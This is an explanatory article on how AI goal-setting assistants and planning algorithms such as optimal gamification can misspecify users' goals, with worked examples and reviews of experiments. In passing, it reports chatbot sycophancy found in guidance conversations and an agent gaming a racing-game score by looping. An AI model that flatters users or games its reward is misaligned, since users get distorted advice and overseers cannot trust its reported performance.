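# How personal AI assistants specify values and misspecify goals when they help people choose what to pursue

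## What a goal-setting assistant does and what it can get wrong

A goal-setting assistant is software that helps a person decide what to pursue, plan how to get there and keep at it. Such assistants range from simple to-do lists with an algorithm behind them to programs that hold a conversation. All of them need some representation of the user's goals and values. A *goal* is an outcome a person commits to pursuing, such as running 5 km by June. A *value* is something a person cares about across situations and uses to judge goals, such as health or loyalty. People seldom specify either completely, so the assistant or its designer fills in the rest, sometimes wrongly. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expected people to turn to assistants even when choosing life goals. They also warned that more autonomous assistants leave more room for accidents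 from misspecified or misinterpreted instructions.

### Four kinds of assistant

Planners use an algorithm to rank the goals and tasks a user enters, based on deadlines and the user's estimate of how much each goal matters. Prompting apps choose when to prompt the user. A walking app, for example, picks moments to suggest a walk and adjusts according to whether the user then gets up. Language-model coaches are products built to discuss goals in conversation. A large example is Google Health Coach, which runs on Google's Gemini models and draws up weekly fitness plans. Subscribers can change a plan by telling it that they are travelling or have a sore knee. According to Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice*, more than 500,000 people tried the coach in preview before a general release that Google set for 19 May 2026. People also ask general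 chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for life advice, although these are not coaching products.

General chatbots have a larger audience than AI wearables or fitness apps, at least for health. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report on a survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. A quarter had used AI for health information or advice, and 59% of those who had done so in the previous 30 days had asked about nutrition or exercise. Of the same recent users, 61% had used a general chatbot, 17% a wearable device with AI features and 8% a nutrition or fitness app, according to West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)* (respondents could pick several). Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 20% of US adults used chatbots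 for diet and fitness information and 10% for emotional support or advice.

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults in Britain. Among weekly users, 31% turned to chatbots at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, a category that included help with important decisions. That figure is a poor guide to the country as a whole, because the respondents were volunteers from an online panel and 93% of them had used a language model, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC that the paper cites.

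No survey question in this report covers whether a chatbot helped someone choose a goal. Conversation logs provide more direct evidence. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a classifier on roughly 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, and 27% of those conversations concerned health and wellness. Claude's users are not a representative sample, and the classifier can mislabel conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49% of messages as "Asking", but that category includes far more than questions about goals. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a 2025 ranking of AI uses that placed organising one's life second and finding purpose third. The ranking drew mainly on Reddit posts, so it is better evidence that people use AI for these purposes than of how many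 do.

### Three translations of one wish

Suppose Ruth tells an assistant that she wants to be healthier. Getting from her values to advice takes three steps. First, Ruth has to turn what she values into a stated goal. Then someone, usually a developer, has to turn the goal into an *objective function*, the quantity the system's design or training leads it to maximise. Finally, the system has to turn the objective into advice. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, divide delegation to an AI system into much the same stages (determining the goal, conveying it, acting on it) and argue that misalignment can enter at any of them.

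Ruth wants to be healthier so that she has energy for her family, but she types "lose 10 kg by June". To reach that target she skips dinner with her children, and she sleeps badly and ends up more tired than before. The assistant may have done its job perfectly, but Ruth had a *misspecified goal*, a personal goal that, as stated, does not serve the person's own values. This happens easily because, as Korinek and Balwit explain, people hold many goals at once and weigh them against each other, often without noticing, so any single goal they write down leaves out most of the others. Their example is a developer who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and is dismayed to find that it also increases political polarisation.

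Now suppose that Ruth chose better and wants to run 5 km with her daughter by June. Her phone can't directly measure her fitness, but it can count steps, so the developer has the system maximise steps. Steps are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. A system that maximises them will favour hours of pacing over a rest day and will never recommend swimming. Such a system has a *misspecified objective*, an objective function that fails to capture the goal or value it was meant to serve. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a starker case, in which an artificial agent learned to maximise its score in a racing game by looping in circles and never finished the race. He adds that maximising a proxy may be disastrous even when the proxy is almost right.

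Chatbots may have a similar problem. Using an automatic grader, Anthropic found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. The company suspects that training for helpfulness and empathy makes it harder for the model to stay neutral when it has only one side of a story and the user pushes back. If so, a training objective that seems kind produces some responses that don't meet the user's needs.

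The last translation can fail even when both the goal and the objective are sound. A system might score plans by Ruth's chance of running 5 km in June without injury, yet schedule hill sprints the day after she mentions a sore knee, because the remark never reached its *user model*, the stored picture of her goals, values, habits and circumstances. In Korinek and Balwit's hiring example, a developer who wants to avoid racial bias removes race from the training data, but the system uses names and addresses as substitutes and discriminates anyway.

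Only Ruth can revise a misspecified goal, though an assistant might help her notice it. The developer has to fix a misspecified objective, which Ruth may never see. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. *'The coach suggested I ditch my dog'* (Blake, 2026) relays a complaint about fitness advice from Fitbit's AI coach. Even if the coach did suggest this, the complaint alone doesn't show whether the user asked for training time above all else, the objective counted only exercise, or the model made a mistake.

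It also matters whose goals the coach pursues. Korinek and Balwit call a system *directly aligned* when it pursues the goals of its operator, the party that creates and controls it. A commercial coach's operator is the company, not Ruth, so a coach that maximises subscription renewals could be directly aligned and still serve her badly. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this is a problem of *social alignment*, which covers the welfare of everyone the system affects.

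### Six targets of alignment

Even an assistant that served only Ruth would need a definition of what serving her means. Gabriel distinguishes six possible definitions. Here is what the assistant would do under each one after Ruth types that she wants to lose 10 kg by June.

| Target | What the assistant does for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Plans the loss of 10 kg by June, however harsh the diet |
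| Expressed intentions | Gathers that she means a safe and lasting loss, and plans for that |
| Revealed preferences | Infers from her late takeaways and long dog walks that she likes both, and helps her to have more of them |
| Informed preferences | Recommends what she would choose if she reasoned well and knew, for instance, that poor sleep explains her tiredness |
| Interest or well-being | Promotes her sleep, fitness and friendships, whatever she happens to ask for |
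| Values | Does what it morally ought to do by her standards or her society's, such as helping her to keep a promise to run with her daughter |

Gabriel uses "values" to mean moral beliefs about what is good and what people ought to promote, which is narrower than the sense in which Ruth values having energy.

Each of these targets has a problem. Literal obedience can harm people by giving them exactly what they ask for, as happened to King Midas. Intentions can rest on false beliefs. Revealed preferences are ambiguous because many different reward functions explain the same behaviour, a problem the technical literature calls *degeneracy*. Exhaustion, for example, would explain Ruth's takeaways as well as a love of noodles would. People also prefer things that harm them, and they adapt to deprivation, so a woman who has had no time to herself for fifteen years may no longer want any. Informed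 preferences avoid some of these errors, but someone has to devise a way to infer what Ruth would want if she were well informed, and a well-informed person can still choose to harm herself.

Well-being is a better target when users might harm themselves, and Gabriel thinks that people broadly agree on its core elements. He objects to using it alone mostly because of other people, since I am not entitled to something just because it is in my interest. For a personal assistant, the more immediate worry is that it would overrule its user. Gabriel prefers principles that combine the targets and let a person direct the system within objective limits. For Ruth, that might mean an assistant that helps her lose weight but declines to write the crash diet.

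The choice of target also determines which errors an assistant can detect. If its target is to follow Ruth's instructions, it has no standard by which to judge "lose 10 kg by June" a mistake. To recognize a misspecified goal, it needs some view of her informed preferences, well-being or values.

### The psychology of goals

*Goal-setting theory*, which Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed, holds that specific and challenging goals lead to better performance than vague ones such as "do your best", provided the goal is attainable and the person is committed to it. By this standard, "run 5 km by June" is a better goal than "be healthier". So is "lose 10 kg by June", even if losing that weight wouldn't make the person healthier. The theory concerns performance and mostly doesn't address whether a goal is worth having. An assistant can easily check a goal for a number and a date, but doing so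 can make a misspecified goal more effective.

Peter Gollwitzer's *implementation intentions* are if-then plans that address the gap between meaning to do something and doing it. Each plan ties a specific cue to a specific action, such as "if I have loaded the dishwasher after dinner, then I put on my running shoes". The person decides once, in advance, and the cue later triggers the action with little further deliberation. A prompting app supplies the cue from outside, but neither the plan nor the app improves the goal that the action serves.

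For that one needs to ask why Ruth is pursuing it. *Self-determination theory*, the work of Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection with others). It orders motives from outside pressure, through guilt, to conviction and enjoyment. Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot applied this to personal goals under the name *self-concordance*, the degree to which a person pursues a goal from interest or conviction and not from pressure. A common measure asks the person to rate four reasons for each goal and computes

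self-concordance = (conviction + enjoyment) − (outside pressure + guilt).

On a scale from 1 to 7, Ruth might rate the weight goal 3 for conviction, 1 for enjoyment, 5 for pressure and 6 for guilt, for a score of −7. If she rates the run 6, 5, 1 and 2 on the same measures, it scores +8. Sheldon and Elliot claim that people put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals and gain more well-being from reaching them.

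Of these ideas, self-concordance comes closest to a test for a misspecified goal, but it relies on what the person believes. If Ruth wrongly believes that her weight makes her tired, the diet scores well even though it is a mistake. An assistant's suggestions don't guarantee a good goal either. In one experiment, people rated an assistant's suggestions below random ones, and researchers have only begun to run trials on the goals that people set with language-model coaches.

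### State, action, reward and policy

The mathematics behind planners and prompting apps treats advice as a sequence of decisions. For example, at each decision point, an app that prompts Ruth to walk has a *state*, which is what it can observe of her situation, such as the hour, the weather, and whether she has been out yet. It takes an *action*, either prompting her or staying silent. It then receives a *reward*, a number defined by the designer, perhaps the steps she takes in the next half hour. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "prompt on dry evenings if she has not walked". In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that bring more reward over time. Some systems also have a model of the environment, which predicts the state that will follow each action.

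The quantity to maximise is the total reward over the long run, often with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. A *value function* gives the total the system can expect from each state onwards. The name is confusing because this "value" is a forecast of reward and has nothing to do with what Ruth cares about.

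The choice of γ can change which policy scores higher. Suppose that two prompts a day bring 900 extra steps daily for ten days, after which Ruth deletes the app, while one prompt a day brings 500 extra steps daily for sixty days. The undiscounted totals are 9,000 and 30,000. With γ at 0.99 per day, one prompt a day still scores higher, by about 22,600 to 8,600. With γ at 0.9, two prompts a day score higher, by about 5,900 to 5,000, so a system that maximises G will nag her. The developer has misspecified the objective by setting γ too low, and Ruth will never see that value.

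Rewards can shape a language-model coach during training, even if it does not collect steps while it talks. To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic had its model write two responses to each of a set of invented relationship problems, and a separate copy of the model graded how well they followed the company's written principles. The grade is a proxy for good guidance, much as the step count was for fitness. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models trained this way, had half its predecessor's rate of sycophancy on relationship guidance. Much else had changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim to know how much of the drop the new training caused.

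## How a planning algorithm turns stated goals into points

Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and colleagues designed rewards to steer a person, using the same mathematics by which rewards steer the software in a walking app. In their method, *optimal gamification*, a user lists goals, says how much each is worth, and adds deadlines and time estimates. An algorithm then gives every task *points* as an incentive. The points signal the task's long-term worth and are set so that the task that looks best right now is also the best one in the long run.

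The method targets procrastination. Important work usually takes effort today and brings its benefits much later, while browsing the web is rewarding immediately. Many apps already award points for chores, but their designers mostly choose the point values by intuition, and badly chosen values can backfire. For example, a firm that pays staff by the hour to review paperwork gives them a reason to create unnecessary paperwork. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Gamification of Behavior Change*, cite a study that found the point system of Habitica, a popular habit app, harmful.

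### The formula

Lieder, in *Life Improvement Science*, a set of lecture slides, writes the number of points as

f(s,a) = γ·E[V*(s′)] − V*(s)

Here s is the current state, which for a to-do list is the record of which tasks are done. The action a is the task the person might do next, and s′ is the state that follows it. V* is the value function of the best possible policy, so V*(s) is the total reward a person could still collect from s onwards by following that policy. E[…] averages over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and γ is the discount factor. The result, f(s,a), is the number of points for doing a in state s.

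A task also has an immediate reward r, which is negative if the task is unpleasant. A short-sighted person, who looks no further than the next hour, compares r + f across tasks when shown the points. Since V*(s) is the same for every task on the list, subtracting it doesn't change their order. The tasks are therefore ranked by r + γ·E[V*(s′)], their long-run worth, and the short-sighted person chooses the task that a perfect planner would choose.

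Suppose Ruth has a free evening and can either browse the web or draft an application for a management course. Later rewards count in full (γ = 1). Browsing has a reward of 2 now and none later, while drafting has a reward of −3 now and 20 later. Without points, browsing looks better because its immediate reward is higher. But drafting is the best option overall, so V*(s) = −3 + 20 = 17. Drafting therefore gets 20 − 17 = 3 points, for a total of −3 + 3 = 0. Browsing gets 0 − 17 = −17 points, for a total of 2 − 17 = −15. The best option always totals 0, and any other option totals less by the amount of reward Ruth would lose by choosing it.

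Suppose Ruth entered 20 only because her manager keeps recommending the course, and that a place on it would really be worth 1 to her. The algorithm has no access to the 1, so it computes the same points as before, although the correct points would reverse the advice.

| Later value of drafting | Option | Reward now | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, as Ruth entered it | Draft | −3 | 20 − 17 = 3 | 0 |
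| 20, as Ruth entered it | Browse | 2 | 0 − 17 = −17 | −15 |
| 1, its true worth to her | Draft | −3 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −4 |
| 1, its true worth to her | Browse | 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |

If Ruth follows the points, she ends up at −3 + 1 = −2. Without them, she would have procrastinated by browsing and ended up at 2. The calculation is correct, but the goal on her list was misspecified, so the points leave her worse off.

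Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues claim that nobody can game points of this form. They rely on the *shaping theorem*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. Suppose a designer gives every state a score and adds a reward for each move equal to the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old one. The theorem shows that such rewards never change which policies are best in any decision problem, and that no other kind of added reward can guarantee this for every problem. Optimal gamification uses V* as the score. When γ is 1, for example, anyone who leaves a state and later returns to it gains no points overall.

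The theorem guarantees that the points won't divert Ruth from the best way to pursue the goals she entered. It compares a model of her situation with the same model plus points, so it doesn't cover whether she entered the right goals. According to the 2019 work, optimal points require perfect knowledge of the person's preferences.

### From the formula to a to-do list

Applying the formula to a real list takes a lot of computing. Each task is either done or not done, so a list of 20 tasks has more than a million possible states, and every further task doubles the number. In *Optimal to-do list gamification*, Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder (2021) found that a standard method needed about 193 seconds for 16 tasks. Their version, which plans first over goals and then over the tasks within each goal, handled 800 tasks in about the same time. In *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning*,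 Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues (2021) extended it to many levels, so that goals contain sub-goals and sub-goals contain tasks. They also dropped the earlier assumption that the user can finish everything on time.

In the model that Consul and colleagues use, each hour of work carries a negative reward. A task can bring a small positive reward if the user marks it as worth doing for its own sake. The user receives the goal's value only after completing every sub-goal marked as essential, and that value is reduced in proportion to any less essential parts left undone. This suits a thesis, which is worth little until the student hands it in, better than it suits Ruth's running. Half a training plan still makes her fitter, but the algorithm gives no points for that benefit unless she enters it separately for each run.

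When a user finishes a goal late, the model multiplies its value by 1/(1 + β), where β is a penalty rate times the time by which the user missed the deadlines. At a rate of 0.1 per day, a goal worth 1,000 points that Ruth finishes five days late earns 1,000/1.5, or about 667 points. A late school essay may well lose value gradually like this, but a course application that arrives five days late is usually worth nothing, and the formula never reduces a value to zero.

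The time estimates also need correcting, because people tend to underestimate how long their work will take, even when they have often been late before. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this bias the *planning fallacy*. Both 2021 versions multiply the user's estimate by 1.39, a figure from a 1967 study of project planning by William King and Talmadge Wilson, and then let the actual duration vary at random around the result. In an example from Stojcheski and colleagues, a student estimates three hours for a set of exercises and the list displays about 4 hours and 11 minutes. Showing the longer time at least lets the student dispute it. But everyone gets the same multiplier, which the designers adopted because they had no better figure. For somebody who estimates accurately, it adds 39% to the estimated time for every task and can make a feasible goal look infeasible.

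To get from the value of a goal to the points on a task, the algorithm works downwards. It begins by treating each goal as if it were a single task and solving that small planning problem. Every goal then has a score η, which is its immediate reward plus its points, much like the totals in Ruth's table. The algorithm divides the value available at that level according to these scores:

share of goal k = e^(η_k) / (e^(η_1) + e^(η_2) + … + e^(η_n))

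The algorithm then repeats the procedure for the sub-goals within each goal, and so on down to the tasks that the user has not divided further. Because the formula uses exponentials, it exaggerates differences between scores. Two sub-goals with scores of 2 and 1 receive 73% and 27% of the value, but with scores of 6 and 1, the higher one receives more than 99%. A modest gap near the top of the list can therefore leave the tasks under one sub-goal with almost no value.

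The model also includes an option to stop working, the *slack-off* action, which gives a small reward indefinitely. This lets the algorithm drop a goal. Consul and colleagues illustrate this with three goals worth 1,000, 500 and 5,000. The last needs 505 units of work but is due in 50 time units. On the finished list, the first tasks of the 1,000 goal get about 1,574 points each, while the best task of the 5,000 goal gets 7, less than the 10.11 for slacking off. A user who follows the points would therefore finish the two smaller goals and then stop.

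That is sensible advice if the inputs are right. But if the user typed 400 hours instead of 40, or entered a deadline they could easily have moved, the goal they value most drops off the list, and they can't tell why from the points.

Consul and colleagues tested accuracy on 28 lists they made up to cover difficult cases. On all 28, a simulated user who always picked the task with the most points collected exactly as much reward as one who followed points from an exact calculation. In a speed test, the algorithm processed a list with 9 goals and 576 tasks within the 30 seconds their server allowed. All 576 tasks were alike in length and importance, so the test is little evidence of how fast the algorithm handles messier lists. No people took part in either test. In the three-goal example, the simulated user finished every task in exactly the estimated time, so the example is no evidence for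 the multiplier of 1.39.

The shortcuts can also cause mistakes. Stojcheski and colleagues describe two equally valuable goals, each with a short task due early and a longer task due later. The best plan alternates between them and meets all four deadlines. Their two-level version completes one goal before it starts the other and misses a deadline, so a user could enter everything correctly and still get a poor plan.

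### Who sets the numbers

A user of these lists supplies a good deal, but the designers settle several quantities that also affect the advice.

| Quantity | Who sets it |
|---|---|
| Goals, sub-goals and tasks | User |
| Value and deadline of each goal | User |
| Time each task will take | User, with the designers' multiplier of 1.39 |
| Which sub-goals are essential, how important each is, and what a task is worth in itself | User |
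| Working hours, today and on a typical day | User |
| Discount factor, cost of an hour's work, penalty rate for lateness | Designers |
| Value of slacking off | Designers |
| Scale of the displayed points, and the permitted range of goal values | Designers |

The value of slacking off matters because, in Stojcheski and colleagues' model, leisure covers everything that isn't on the list. They set this value to an arbitrary small positive number and left the question of how much people value their leisure to later research. Most people don't put dinner with their children on a to-do list. Unless Ruth enters hers as a goal, the model counts it as slacking off and gives it a fixed value that she didn't choose, even though it is one of the things she values most.

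The two-level version also uses a constant cost of work per unit of time, regardless of how much the user dreads the task, so an hour spent on a tax return counts the same as an hour of gardening.

If a goal's value, or its value per hour of work, falls outside a preset range, the user has to change the list before the algorithm will process it. This check can catch an extra zero typed by mistake, but it would accept Ruth's 20 if 20 were within the range.

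Finally, the designers decide how to display the points. Raw totals like Ruth's, with 0 for the best option and negative numbers for the rest, would be discouraging on a to-do list. Stojcheski and colleagues scale the points slightly and shift them all by the same amount, so that they add up to the total value of the user's goals. Their student gave a master's degree a value of 5,000, a mathematics course 1,000 and a seminar 500. On the day's list, exercises were worth 686 points, writing them up 684, a reading for the seminar 683 and the exam regulations 619. These precise figures look more authoritative than they should, because they depend on three round numbers that the student typed in.

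### Four experiments from 2019

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested the method on people before either of these extensions existed. In 2019 they published four online experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay. The studies predate language-model coaches and are best read as early evidence about points.

In one experiment, 186 players flew an aeroplane between six cities in a game. Each flight made a profit or a loss, and the most profitable circuit included losses that put people off. Every flight had a 1 in 6 chance of being the last in its round, so the researchers set γ to 5/6, the probability that the round would continue. Players who saw the true profits lost a median of 18.75 points per round, while those whose displayed profits included the computed points gained a median of 5.00. Both groups were scored on the true profits.

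Another group received the kind of bonus a designer might invent, 50 points for every flight towards the most lucrative city and no penalty for flying away from it. This bonus violates the shaping theorem. It made a bad short cut look better than the best route, and players did no better than they would have with no bonus.

In another experiment, with 316 players, the researchers kept the profits unchanged and displayed the points as stars. When the stars combined profit and points in a single number, the median result rose from a loss of 0.73 to a gain of 0.17 per round in the game's currency. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance when players had to add the stars to the profit themselves. Computed advice apparently needs to be effortless to use, which also means people can follow it without examining it.

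The best-known result comes from a real to-do list. Participants had ten days to write five pieces, and anyone who finished all five earned a $20 bonus. With computed points, 46 of 54 people (85%) finished them all, compared with 32 of 57 (56%) without them. Scientific American's *“Cognitive Prosthesis” Enhances Productivity* reported the same percentages but gave the number of participants as 120. Nine of those 120 declined to continue after signing up, which left 111. Mike Oaksford, a psychologist who had no part in the study, called the difference "quite impressive".

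The comparison group of 57 included 28 people who saw the same number of points beside every task. They finished no more often than people with a plain list (54% and 59%), so the presence of points alone doesn't explain the effect. The 85% figure combines people who saw the computed values as points, of whom 79% finished, and people who saw them as dollars, of whom 92% finished. Each of these groups had fewer than 30 people, so the gap between them could easily be chance. Most of the benefit came from getting people started. Computed values raised the share who completed at least one assignment from 60% to 87%, and about 95% of those who completed one went on to complete them all, with or without the tool.

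The last experiment offered two projects of five writing tasks each. They took about the same amount of work, but one paid $20 and the other $1. The algorithm gave negative points to the tasks in the $1 project. Only 11% of the people who saw these computed points worked on any of those tasks, compared with 33% of the people without points and 42% of those whose points rewarded longer tasks. More people completed the $20 project with computed points (42%) than without (35%), but the difference could be due to chance. In the exit survey, the people with computed points reported no less freedom to choose than the others, although only about 50 people answered those questions.

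In all four experiments, the researchers fixed the tasks and their values. Participants didn't have to judge whether the essays deserved ten days of attention, because the screen showed the $20 value that the algorithm also used. The results therefore show that computed points can help people pursue a goal they have been given, but not that points help anyone choose a goal. Researchers who later used the algorithm to recommend goals could not rely on these results to support that use. The two-project experiment comes closest to a choice, but the stated dollar values had already determined which project was better. If someone had swapped the two values in the software, the same method would have assigned its negative points to the $20 project.

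### What later tests found

In a notice titled *Article about To-Do List Gamification Project in Scientific American* (2019), the Rationality Enhancement Group promised field experiments with a to-do list app for everyday use. The 2021 papers focused on accuracy and speed. A field test of computed points followed in 2024, but it used them to support a habit rather than a to-do list.

Lieder and colleagues built a chatbot that helped people drink water before meals. Their model gives a habit a strength s between 0 and 1, which rises each time the person performs the habit and falls each time they skip it. In this model, the long-term benefit of one more repetition is 1 − s, and the chatbot multiplies this by the largest number of points it can award. If that number is 13, the first glass, at strength 0, earns 13 points and a glass at strength 0.6 earns 5. The reward therefore shrinks as the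 habit gets stronger, and the person loses points for skipping a glass.

The 40-day experiment compared 43 people who used this chatbot with 48 who had the same chatbot without the points and 51 who received neither feedback nor reminders. During the intervention, people with points reported drinking water as intended 14.71 times on average, against 11.64 times in each of the other groups. Habit strength, measured by questionnaire, rose in all three groups with no significant difference between them. After the intervention ended, the group that had received points performed the habit about as often as the others.

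The points changed what people reported drinking while the points were on offer, but the study found no lasting effect. The method's designers had hoped to show more. Because the researchers had decided in advance that everyone should drink more water, the study is again evidence about how people pursue a goal, not how they choose one.

*Gamification Box* (Ozaslan, Sadraddini and Marti, 2026) tested a simpler tool, which rewards periods of work with breaks of the user's choosing, such as video clips, and does not compute what a task is worth. The study asked 118 people to memorise nonsense syllables. Those who watched clips of their own choice between sessions rated the task 3.90 out of 5 for fun, compared with 3.45 among those who watched a public service advertisement. The two groups remembered similar numbers of syllables, averaging 8.24 and 7.61 respectively. The five-minute task was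 too short to test whether enjoyment would keep people working for longer, but a user's report that an assistant makes work more fun is weak evidence that the work is going better.

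## Why one assistant's goal suggestions were rated below random ones

In the 2019 experiments, the researchers supplied the goals. Some of those researchers later asked whether the same kind of planning algorithm could help people decide which goal to take up next. *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype built for this purpose and an online experiment with 259 participants. On average, participants rated the algorithm's picks as less useful and less interesting than goals the software drew at random from their own lists.

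### From a life goal to a suggestion

The prototype was a web application. Users first named the most important thing they wanted to get done by the end of their lives and estimated how many hours it would take. This life goal had a value of 100%. Users could then divide it into milestones, or major steps, and add other goals with their own milestones. For each additional goal, they entered a time estimate in hours and a value relative to the life goal, such as 10%. Any hours that the milestones didn't account for went into an extra task called "everything else".

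The user then clicked a button labelled "Which of these goals should I focus on first?" and the website sent the list to a server. The server ran the two-level algorithm that Stojcheski and colleagues had designed for to-do lists and returned points for each milestone within two or three seconds. The application then went beyond ordinary to-do list gamification by dividing each milestone's points by the hours it would take and ranking the milestones by the result. It recommended the goal containing the top milestone, followed by the goal containing the runner-up, and listed the user's other goals below in order.

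The designers wanted the assistant to suggest goals that were better for users, on average, than the ones they would have chosen on their own. They predicted that people would find the suggested goals useful, interesting and far-sighted.

### Three groups and their ratings

Lieder and colleagues recruited about 86 people for each of three groups through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and excluded the 7.3% who failed an attention check. Everyone began by listing their goals for the week and rating the most important one. Two groups then had to enter at least five goals for the next month into the application, with at least two milestones each. One of these groups saw the algorithm's suggestion, and the other saw a goal the software picked at random from those they had entered. The third group listed their goals for the following week and chose the most important themselves,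 without using the application.

Participants filled in a questionnaire about how useful, interesting and attainable the suggested or chosen goal was, and where it fit among their larger goals. They also answered three questions about their motivation (how likely they were to pursue the goal, how motivated they felt and how strongly they wanted to prioritise it) and estimated how many hours they would spend on it in the next week.

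| Measure | Algorithm's suggestion | Random suggestion | Own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with suggestions, mean (−3 to 3) | 0.61 | 0.57 | Not applicable |
| Motivation, median (out of 10) | 6.3 | 6 | 8 |
| Self-concordance, median | 2 | No figure given | 4 |
| Hours planned for next week, median | 2 | No figure given | 8 |
| Hours planned for next week, mean | 3.5 | No figure given | 16.2 |

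The algorithm's suggestions were rated less useful (p = .002) and less interesting (p = .0001) than random ones. They also fit less well among the person's larger goals (p = .003), which was the experiment's measure of far-sightedness. All three results contradicted the designers' predictions, but the differences were small. Whether a suggestion came from the algorithm or was random explained about 3% of the variation in usefulness ratings and 2% of the variation in interest ratings. The paper gives no average ratings for these measures, so it isn't clear how many points on the scale separated the two kinds of suggestion.

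Goals people chose themselves outscored the algorithm's suggestions on usefulness and interest by more than random suggestions did. They also scored much higher than the algorithm's suggestions on motivation and planned hours. Motivation did not differ detectably between the two groups that received suggestions.

Satisfaction with the suggestions was mildly positive whether people received the algorithm's suggestions or random ones, so a developer who had asked only about satisfaction would have had no warning of a problem. People who received the algorithm's suggestions also gave the application a median overall rating of +1.5 on a scale from −5 to +5. But they reported less positive emotion, more negative emotion and less intention to use the application again than people who received random suggestions.

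### How a chore beats a life goal

Lieder and colleagues blame the low ratings on the division by hours. They think the ranking depended mostly on how little time a goal would take and hardly at all on how much it was worth, so the assistant recommended small goals that people could finish quickly.

Suppose Ruth's life goal is to set up a running club for the children in her town, which would take 2,000 hours. She also wants to clear out the garage, which would take 4 hours and is worth a thousandth as much to her. For simplicity, each goal is a single task whose points equal its value. If Ruth rates the running club at 100, the garage should get 0.1, but the application's scale ran from 1% to 100%, so the lowest value she can enter is 1.

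| Goal | Value | Hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running club | 100 | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| Garage, at its true value | 0.1 | 4 | 0.025 |
| Garage, at the lowest value allowed | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The garage would score half as much as the running club at its true value, but it scores five times as much at the lowest value allowed. Any goal that takes less than 20 hours will beat the running club, however trivial it is, because 1 divided by anything under 20 is more than the club's 0.05. The values on such a list can differ by a factor of 100 at most, while the hours can easily differ by a factor of 1,000, so the hours will often decide the ranking.

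The scale would cause problems even if Ruth never gave a rating near its lower end. Lieder and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people are not very sensitive to differences between large values, and they suspect users underestimated how much more their biggest goals mattered than their smallest ones. A compressed scale may have made this worse. If Ruth gives the garage a 5 because 1 seems too low, it will beat the running club by a factor of 25.

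Bad time estimates cause a similar problem. Ruth thinks the garage will take 4 hours. If it really takes 25, then even at a value of 1 it earns only 0.04 an hour and should lose to the club. The algorithm's standard correction for optimism can't change the order of her goals, because it multiplies every estimate by 1.39, and only a correction that differs between goals could reorder them. The garage's 4 hours become 5.56, the club's 2,000 become 2,780, and the garage still wins by a factor of five.

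A finer scale wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the application had a misspecified objective as well as inaccurate inputs. If the garage were worth 0.5, and Ruth could enter that, it would earn 0.125 an hour and still come first. That may be good advice for a free Saturday, since someone who will eventually do everything on a list gets more benefit sooner by starting with the tasks that bring the most value per hour. But the designers wanted to direct people to important, far-sighted goals, and new chores keep coming up. If Ruth always has another four-hour job to add, the running club may never reach the top.

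Dividing points by hours has a further problem, which the authors don't mention. Points of the kind described in the previous section already account for the time a task takes, and Consul and colleagues define the best policy as always choosing the task with the most points. The theory gives no reason to think that the task with the most points *per hour* is the best one. Stojcheski and colleagues also add an equal amount to every task's points for display, and once the points are divided by hours, this amount can reverse the tasks' order. On their student's list, the exercises earn 686 points for an estimated three hours, or about 229 an hour. If reading the exam regulations takes half an hour, its 619 points come to 1,238 an hour, which puts it far ahead of the exercises. If the prototype's server returned points in this form, short milestones had an advantage even when nobody misjudged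 a value.

Because the application ranked milestones, how a user divided up a goal could also affect the ranking. If Ruth had listed "email the council about a pitch" as a one-hour milestone, it might have put the running club at the top. The recommendation would then have been right, but only because she happened to split off a small first step.

The direct evidence that the algorithm favoured quick goals is limited. Lieder and colleagues do not report how long the suggested goals were expected to take or what values people had assigned to them. They describe the suggestions as more actionable than both random goals and people's own, but their reported test found that the suggestions were not significantly more attainable than random goals (p = .21). The comparison with people's own goals contains an error, because the reported F statistic of 0.98 would give a p-value of about .32, not .0078.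 Perhaps only one of the reported numbers is wrong, but readers can't tell which, so they should not rely on the result. The points-per-hour explanation is persuasive because the arithmetic supports it and it fits the low usefulness ratings, but the experiment did not test it by comparing the algorithm with one that used a different ranking rule.

### Bad ranking and lost autonomy

The group that received random suggestions used the same application as the algorithm's group, entered the same kinds of information and was also told which goal to prioritise. If people dislike being told what to do, that should have lowered both groups' ratings equally. The lower ratings for usefulness and interest in the algorithm's group therefore suggest that the ranking rule was the cause.

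Motivation, however, was about as low after a random suggestion as after one from the algorithm, and higher when people chose for themselves. Lieder and colleagues interpret this as a loss of autonomy, in line with self-determination theory. If they are right, a better ranking rule would have improved the suggestions but left people reluctant to follow them.

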